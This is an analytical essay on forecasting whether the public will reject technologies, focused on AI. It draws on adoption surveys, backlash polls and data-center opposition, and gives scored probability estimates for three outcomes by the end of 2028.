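Orben describes a cycle that has repeated with television, video games and social media. A technology becomes popular with young people and alarms their elders, and politicians ask scientists whether it does harm. The scientists start almost from scratch each time, and before they can agree, concern shifts to a newer technology. On this account, alarm about the old technology fades even though people have not given it up.

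If Orben is right, heavy coverage is partly a sign of popularity. But she was explaining why research on these panics makes so little progress, and all her main examples are technologies that spread. Her paper therefore can't show how often alarm comes before a technology fails.

Calestous Juma, a scholar of technology policy at Harvard, studied organized resistance to innovation in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). His cases include coffee, the printing press, margarine, refrigeration, recorded music and GM crops. He argues that people resist less out of ignorance than because they expect to lose income, power or a way of life, while the benefits are spread more thinly or arrive later.

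American dairy farmers fought margarine for decades. Congress taxed it from 1886 to 1950, and in 1902 raised the tax on margarine colored to look like butter. By the end of the 1950s Americans were eating more margarine than butter. The American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making most commercial recordings in 1942, and ended the strike by 1944 after record companies agreed to pay into a union fund. In both cases loud, well-organized opponents won taxes, payments and delay, but they did not stop the public from buying the product.

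One of Juma's newer cases, a fast-growing GM salmon, ended differently. American regulators approved it in 2015 after about 20 years of argument, but many supermarkets had promised not to sell it. AquaBounty, which developed the salmon, ran short of money and stopped farming fish in December 2024, before most shoppers had the chance to accept or refuse it.

Juma did not choose his cases at random, and neither he nor Orben measured how the volume of protest related to the outcome. Their histories suggest that protest is better evidence of coming rules and delays than of consumers giving up a technology. But a delay can be long enough to make a forecast right. Someone who predicted in 1902 that margarine would not replace butter within 40 years would have been right.

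A small number of determined refusers could also limit adoption by influencing others. In a simulation by Gonçalves and colleagues, everybody eventually adopts when social influence is at full strength, even if advertising wins over only 1 percent at the start. When 2 percent of the population refuses to follow the majority, adoption stops at about half. Refusers no longer have this effect once advertising wins over at least as many people. Because the people are simulated, the result shows only that such an outcome is possible.

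To test a forecast based on protest, a reader should count decisions instead of articles. A decision is a canceled permit, a law in force, or a retailer's removal of the product, and it should come from an institution with the power to stop the technology. If the forecast is about consumers, the reader should check whether the protesters themselves have stopped using the technology.

### Ratings of the product, and a forecast of no change

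Forecasters can also judge a product by its qualities. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, tested how much this helps. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults, recruited online, which of 65 consumer technologies their households owned. Respondents also rated the technologies they recognized on qualities such as usefulness, enjoyment and ease of use. In 2025 a second survey of 683 people recorded ownership again.

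The researchers left out one technology at a time, fitted a model to the other 64, and predicted ownership of the missing one. They then repeated this with ratings from two AI models.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other technologies | 15.1 |
| Years since launch | 14.4 |
| Years since launch and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Years since launch and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
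| Years since launch and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Human ratings reduced the error by 17 percent compared with age alone. The average miss was still large, at 12 points, which could separate a niche product from one in a fifth of homes. The AI ratings did much better, but the models produced them in 2026, when it was publicly known which products had become common. Vartanova and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of the models and found no sign that this knowledge had affected the ratings. They could not run the check on the 65 products themselves, because every version's training data already included how those had fared.

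None of the ratings helped to predict changes in ownership. Predicting that ownership in 2025 would equal ownership in 2022 gave an average error of 3.2 points. A model that used only 2022 ownership and the product's age had an average error of 2.6 points, and adding human or AI ratings left it at about 2.6. Three years is a short time and ownership of most of the products barely changed, so ratings might do better over a decade.

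The result is still useful for judging rejection forecasts. In this sample, ownership changed by about 3 points in three years, so a 15-point loss for a common product in that time would be about five times the usual change. Forecasting such a loss requires stronger evidence than a list of the product's faults, which its owners have usually known about for years.

The study also shows how to word a forecast of low adoption so that it can be checked. It predicts ownership of 11 new products in 2027, when anyone can repeat the survey to score the predictions. For the 1X Neo, a humanoid robot for the home, it predicts 1.0 percent ownership with Claude's ratings and 0.4 percent with GPT's.

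### A checklist

1. Write the forecast down as a population, a measure, a level and a date. If it has none of these, leave the base rate where it is.
2. Find the original study behind the news reports, and count it once.
3. For a survey, separate firm refusers from people who are waiting. Look for what people did after giving similar answers about a similar product.
4. For complaints from new users, find out how long they had used the product, and what those who kept using it thought a month later.
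5. For a fitted curve, hide the last few years and refit it. Then refit it with twice the ceiling.
6. For protest, name the institution that could stop the technology and check what it has decided so far.
7. Compare the forecast with the no-change baseline, and ask what evidence justifies the difference.

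## AI adoption: the forecasts so far and the weight to give new ones

Commentators began to doubt that AI would last when ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was seven months old. In early July 2023 Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, reported that visits to ChatGPT's site had fallen by almost 10 percent in June, the first monthly fall since its launch. Visits fell again in July and August. A Similarweb analyst thought the novelty had worn off, and some commentators called the chatbot a fad.

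Website visits had the same weakness as the Google searches from which Cannarella and Spechler forecast the end of Facebook. OpenAI had released a phone app in May, and the visit counts left out people who switched to it. Many students had also just gone on vacation. Visits rose again in September and passed their old record about a year after the first fall. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. The fad forecast was therefore wrong by both measures, although a narrower prediction that visits would set no new record within six months would have been right.

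American surveys show similar growth. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49 percent of adults were using AI chatbots in February 2026, and about one in four used them daily. In the summer of 2024, 33 percent said they had ever used one. That earlier figure includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so current use has probably grown by more than 16 points.

The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, shows how often people used AI for personal purposes at three points in 2025.

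| How often adults use AI in everyday life | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14 percent | 19 percent | 21 percent |
| Weekly | 12 percent | 15 percent | 16 percent |
| Occasionally | 23 percent | 25 percent | 26 percent |
| Never | 51 percent | 42 percent | 38 percent |

Daily users rose from 29 percent of all users in April to 33 percent in November, despite the influx of newcomers. The November poll had 1,090 respondents and a margin of error of about 3 points, so the change since August is barely distinguishable from chance, but the change since April is more clearly so.

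### Business use and the Census Bureau's questions

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It showed that AI use among companies with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14 percent in July to about 12 percent. The data came from a US Census Bureau survey that asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Each business answers only once every twelve weeks, so the chart averaged six surveys at a time to cover the whole sample.

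Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later and found that 40.7 percent of those companies used AI. The two figures are not comparable because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes uses such as marketing and bookkeeping.

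Even so, a rough test is possible. Large companies stood at about 12 percent on the old question in September 2025 and about 30 percent on the new one by February 2026. Suppose that the whole difference came from the wording and that no company took up AI in between. The new question would then give 2.5 times the old answer, and October's figure would be equivalent to:

40.7 ÷ 2.5 = 16 percent

That is above the supposed peak of 14 percent, and any real growth over the winter would make it higher. The ratio may have changed, but it would have had to rise to about 2.9 to bring the October figure down to the old peak. Apollo's claim can't be scored strictly because its measure no longer exists, but it is wrong on the lenient score.

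Smaller businesses have also continued to adopt AI. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that, on the survey's old question, the share of all businesses using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. On the new question, it rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Anyone scoring later forecasts of business use will face another break in the series. Since October 19 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", a name that a presidential order imposed, and some owners may not realize that this means the AI they already use.

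Skeptics have better evidence in how little many firms use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent of their firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. In the Census Bureau's survey, 95.7 percent of businesses said in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their number of employees. Wide use does not yet mean that firms depend on AI, because a firm that has reorganized nothing around a tool can easily stop paying for it.

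In June 2025, Gartner predicted that by the end of 2027 companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their projects for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The forecast has a number and a deadline, but checking it would require a count of the projects. A high cancellation rate could also accompany rapid growth, because companies that try many projects at once tend to drop many of them.

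### Forecasters who expected too little

Most growth forecasts in the earlier cases were too high, but those for AI over the past 18 months have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

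| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4 percent (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
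| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |

Consumers who avoid AI because it makes mistakes may change their minds if the mistakes become rarer, and forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. Todd notes that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The revenue figures also show that customers were spending more than forecasters expected, which suggests that the market is not rejecting AI.

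Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because it can rise when existing customers buy more. The share of work tasks is a closer measure, and the forecasts for it were off by less than 2 points. Todd also chose which forecasts to include and graded his own. He concedes that one of his, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. He and most of the other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

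### The case for a backlash

Forecasts that Americans will turn against AI usually rely on polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Most Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was developing too quickly. In the surveys that Roser compared, 17 percent of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good". Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

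Opinion of AI has also worsened over the past year. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share was nearly half.

The longer-term trend is less clear. Gallup notes that attitudes in its series improved for two years before worsening in 2026. Pew Research Center has asked the same basic question since 2021, and its series shows one large jump.

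| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 percent | 45 percent | 18 percent |
| 2022 | 38 percent | 46 percent | 15 percent |
| 2023 | 52 percent | 36 percent | 10 percent |
| 2024 | 51 percent | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| 2025 | 50 percent | 38 percent | 10 percent |
| 2026 | 52 percent | 37 percent | 9 percent |

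Concern jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release and has stayed within 2 points since. Chatbot use grew by about half between 2024 and 2026 with no matching change in this series. Use and dislike have therefore risen together over the past year in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls, and over the whole period since 2021, but not in every year in between. This weakens the case for forecasting rejection more than a steady rise in both would, because it suggests that changes in opinion do little to predict changes in use.

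### Opposition to data centers

Local opposition to data centers is stronger evidence of a backlash because it has already stopped some projects. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 percent of adults opposed building one in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, and Gallup has never found more than 63 percent against one since it began asking in 2001. Half of opponents cited data centers' use of resources such as water and energy, while most supporters cited economic benefits, especially jobs.

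Opposition was also growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of adults opposed local data centers in a survey that ended in March, and 61 percent in one that ended in July. Opposition was highest among younger adults, who use chatbots the most.

Polls that word the question differently get a different result. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new local data center, 28 percent would oppose it, and the rest took neither side. Support dropped to 23 percent if the center added $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. Many people therefore seem to object to the costs rather than to AI, so a developer that paid for its own power supply might face less opposition than the Gallup figure suggests.

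Several organizations count the data center projects that opponents stop, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, also counts delayed projects. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports 75 projects in three months, worth about as much as those in all of 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's lower figures for the next quarter. Relae, a climate company, counts projects that community opposition stopped. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives Relae's number of projects for the third quarter, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives their value. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on the news site's own survey of public records.

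| Count | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, stopped by opposition | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 | No figure |
| Relae, stopped by opposition | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap, canceled | 2026 to early October | No figure | More than $260 billion |

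Relae's projects average $4 billion each and Data Center Watch's about $1.7 billion, so the two evidently count different things. Data Center Watch's figures suggest that opposition weakened from the first quarter to the second, while Relae's suggest that it more than doubled in a year. No tracker in the table subtracts projects that developers later moved to another site. The totals show that opponents often win, but not how much less the industry will build.

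Governments have begun to restrict data centers before developers choose a site. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a block of up to a year on large new ones, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The state is pausing environmental permits for the largest type while it writes rules to protect electricity customers and the environment, according to the governor's press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire). The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026).

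Elsewhere, Data Center Watch counted moratorium proposals in 14 states by March, from both parties, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes such temporary restrictions as a way for officials to gain time to write rules. A pause of this kind could end in a ban or in permits with conditions.

In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to children. Three months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Both are signs that politicians in both parties see little risk in limiting AI, though most bills in Congress never become law.

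In its May 13, 2026 article on data centers, Gallup also made a forecast that is old enough to score. It said that such intense opposition was likely to lead to grassroots activism and legal challenges, and that data centers "could become an important campaign issue". The forecast of activism was right, though Data Center Watch had already counted opposition groups in 49 states before Gallup published. The remark about campaigns can't be scored, because "could" is compatible with any outcome.

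| Forecast | Date | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is a fad (commentators) | Summer 2023 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Companies will cancel over 40 percent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 (Gartner) | June 2025 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| AI use is trending down at large companies (Apollo) | September 2025 | No verdict | Wrong |
| Opposition to data centers will lead to activism (Gallup) | May 2026 | Right | Right |

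The only correct forecast was about opposition to buildings. The two wrong ones were about users.

### Why people use what they dislike

Some people who worry about AI also use it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots and 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. These add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, belong to both groups. The true overlap is probably much larger. Among adults under 30, 66 percent used chatbots and 48 percent expected AI to harm society.

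Someone who fears that other people will lose their jobs to AI would do almost nothing to protect those jobs by giving up a chatbot, and would lose its help every day. Voting for a candidate who promises to regulate AI, or signing a petition against a data center, requires much less sacrifice.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern across countries. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid for the future, and called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". This is weak evidence about individuals, because the people who worry could be those who don't use AI, and wealthy countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

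People do refuse AI for particular purposes. In the AP-NORC poll, only 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the November 2026 elections, and 10 percent to decide how to vote. A forecast that Americans would not trust AI to help them decide how to vote would have been right so far, though the low figures may partly reflect how new it is to ask a chatbot about an election.

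### AI and the earlier cases

AI resembles each of the earlier technologies in some respects. The entries in the table are rough judgments.

| Technology | Who decides | Embedded use | Pressure from employers | Ease of leaving | Dependence on local sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Farmer | Very common | None | Easy for farmers, hard for shoppers | Slight |
| Microwave oven | Household | None | None | Easy | None |
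| Nuclear power | Utility and government | Nearly all of it | None | Hard | Heavy |
| Social media | User | Slight | Slight | Easy, unless friends stay | Slight |
| Smartphone | Buyer | None | Some | Awkward | Slight |
| AI | User, employer or maker of another product | Common | Some | Easy for chatbots, hard for embedded AI | Heavy, but sites can move |

Consumers decide for themselves whether to open a chatbot, as they do whether to buy a microwave oven. But an employer may choose the software an office uses, and a search company decides whether to put an AI summary at the top of its results. Refusing AI altogether would mean refusing the chatbot, the office software and the search summaries. Pew Research Center found that roughly one American in three owns a smart speaker, and that AI-equipped doorbells and thermostats are less common. Like GM corn syrup, these devices put a technology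 in homes whose owners may never have decided to adopt it.

Pressure to use AI at work has no close counterpart in earlier cases such as the microwave. NORC found that the share of adults who never used AI at work fell from 58 to 45 percent between April and November 2025, while daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent. NORC did not ask whether employers required it, and some of these workers presumably chose AI because it saved them time. Either way, people who use AI for their jobs would be slower to stop than people who use it for fun.

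Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a social network because users don't have to leave friends behind. Many people could suddenly abandon one company's chatbot, but they could switch to a rival. In Pew's survey, 44 percent of adults had used ChatGPT, 24 percent Google's Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI and 6 percent Anthropic's Claude. These figures add up to 105 percent, or about two chatbots per user. A forecast that people will abandon a particular chatbot could easily be right, as a similar forecast was for MySpace, while AI use as a whole keeps growing.

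AI resembles nuclear power mainly in that both need large, expensive buildings that neighbors can oppose at a hearing. But a computer in one state can answer a question from almost anywhere, whereas electricity is costly to send long distances. Data centers also take less time to build than reactors did, so a delay adds less interest. If opponents stopped every new data center, the existing ones would keep running, and people would notice slower answers, higher prices or tighter limits on use before they lost access. Similarly, American nuclear output grew for decades after utilities stopped ordering reactors.

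### Three forecasts to the end of 2028

The claim that the public will reject AI combines at least three predictions that each need their own probability: that fewer Americans will use AI, that local opposition will hold back data centers, and that a law will block some AI systems.

Each forecast below starts from a base rate expressed as odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 25 percent means odds of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by a factor. A factor of 2 means the evidence is twice as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. Nobody has measured these factors, so they are judgments, and another forecaster could choose different ones.

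### Will fewer Americans use AI?

The test is whether a Pew survey in 2028 finds that no more than 46 percent of adults use AI chatbots, at least 3 points below the February 2026 figure. A smaller drop could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two surveys of this size is about 2 points.

Forecasts that consumers will reject AI belong with forecasts that people would abandon a technology already in wide use. All four forecasts of that kind in the case histories were wrong, which gives a starting estimate of 17 percent for the chance that a new one will come true.

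| Step | Factor | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 17 percent |
| Use is still growing fast | 0.2 | 4 percent |
| Users can switch between rival chatbots | 0.67 | 3 percent |
| Opinion has worsened, especially among the young | 1.5 | 4 percent |

Growth gets the largest adjustment because use would have to stop growing and then fall within three years. Ownership of the 65 products that Vartanova and colleagues followed changed by only about 3 points over such a period. Switching matters because the test counts people who use any chatbot. The last factor raises the estimate because people under 30 are the heaviest users and among the most hostile, so total use would fall noticeably if they acted on their dislike.

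The forecast may be most likely to come true because people change how they use AI. If assistants in phones and office software replace separate chatbots, a survey question about chatbots could show a decline while AI use rises, so anyone scoring the forecast should also check a broader question about AI use.

"Fall" could also mean a drop from a later peak, which is more likely. If 65 percent of adults used chatbots in 2027 and 61 percent in 2028, use would have fallen but would still be well above its 2026 level. A probability of about 10 percent seems reasonable for such a drop, since growth often ends with a small dip.

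### Will local opposition hold back data centers?

Data center construction will almost certainly fall short of some plan. Six of the seven old projections of nuclear capacity were too high, and developers often announce more than they intend to build. It is harder to predict whether opponents will be responsible, so the forecast is that local refusals, lawsuits and moratoriums will leave the United States, by the end of 2028, with at least a tenth less new data center capacity than developers planned in December 2026 to open by then. Projects that move elsewhere and open on time do not count as losses.

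This is a block forecast. The strict base rate for those is 25 percent, from one hit in six.

| Step | Factor | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 25 percent |
| A tenth is a lower bar than most block forecasters set | 2 | 40 percent |
| Officials and developers are already canceling projects | 3 | 67 percent |
| Developers can move to other sites | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Other shortages may limit building first | 0.6 | 38 percent |

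A shortfall of a tenth is easier to reach than the outcome in most of the earlier block forecasts, which was that an industry would end or shrink. The next factor reflects canceled projects and the order in New York, both decisions by people with the power to stop construction. Heatmap's total of $260 billion is a tenth of the $2.6 trillion in planned building. The shortfall would be that large if every project in the count had been due to open by 2028 and none moved. But many large projects take years to fill with equipment, and some will reappear elsewhere.

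The last factor is that a building boom can end for reasons other than protest. Slower demand and high costs would probably have ended the nuclear reactor boom even without protesters. Data centers need memory chips, transformers and connections to the grid. If any of these runs short, a project may open late even in a town that wants it, and opponents in other towns will have made little difference. Trackers list a single immediate cause for each cancellation, but the cancellations have more than one cause.

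### Will a federal law block some AI systems?

Laws already block some AI systems. The European Union has banned several uses since February 2025, including most systems that infer the emotions of workers and pupils. Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional in 2025. New state laws of this kind are close to certain by 2028, so the question needs a definition narrow enough to exclude them.

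The test is whether, between December 2026 and the end of 2028, the president signs, or Congress enacts over a veto, a bill that either bars companies from offering some type of AI system to the public or to children, or lets an agency or court keep a system off the market.

| Step | Factor | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for blocks | | 25 percent |
| Congress passes few contested technology bills | 0.4 | 12 percent |
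| The president has promoted AI | 0.6 | 7 percent |
| Several kinds of law would count, including child protection | 2.5 | 17 percent |
| Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast | 2 | 29 percent |

Even popular bills are unlikely to become law. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. A narrower bill can have a better chance. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That law would not meet the test because it punishes what people do with a system.

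The GUARD Act would count, because it keeps a type of chatbot away from children. Without the factor for several kinds of law, which mainly reflects child protection, the estimate would be 14 percent. The White House order that led the Census Bureau to rename AI is titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which suggests that the president has little interest in banning AI. But a president who promotes AI in general could still sign a bill about children.

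### How wide the ranges are

The base rates come from very few cases, so a single figure for each forecast would be too precise. One way to get a range is to apply the same adjustments to both ends of each base rate's 95 percent interval.

| Forecast for the end of 2028 | Base rate and interval | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer US adults use AI chatbots | 17 percent (under 1 to 52) | 4 percent | Under 1 to 18 percent |
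| Opposition cuts new data center capacity by a tenth | 25 percent (4 to 58) | 38 percent | 7 to 71 percent |
| A new federal law blocks some AI systems | 25 percent (4 to 58) | 29 percent | 5 to 62 percent |

The ranges leave out any error in the factors, so they should be even wider. The estimates for data centers and for a law are too similar for the evidence to clearly favor one. The estimate for use is much lower, and even the top of its range, 18 percent, is below the main estimates for the other two.

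The three questions are also connected. If opponents prevented enough construction, AI companies might raise prices or limit free use, and some people would stop using chatbots as a result. A strict federal law could do the same. Institutions would have caused this fall in adoption, but in a survey it could look the same as people turning against chatbots. Anyone scoring the forecast should therefore look at prices and limits as well as the number of users.

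### What a new forecast should change

Suppose a columnist now predicts that Americans will give up AI. If commentators make such predictions about 80 percent of the technologies that people later abandon and 50 percent of those that last, the column multiplies the odds of a fall in use by 1.6, which raises the estimate from 4 to 6 percent. If the columnist relies on the polls above, the increase should be smaller or zero, because the estimate already takes them into account.

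A change in behavior would justify a larger revision. One example would be two successive NORC polls that asked the same question and found the share of daily users falling by more than the margin of error. If that result were ten times as likely before a lasting fall in use as in a period of growth, the estimated chance of such a fall would rise from 4 to 29 percent. For data centers, the most useful new evidence would be a count of canceled projects that excludes those developers rebuilt elsewhere. For a federal law, it would be a vote by a full chamber of Congress, since a new bill shows only that someone has introduced it.
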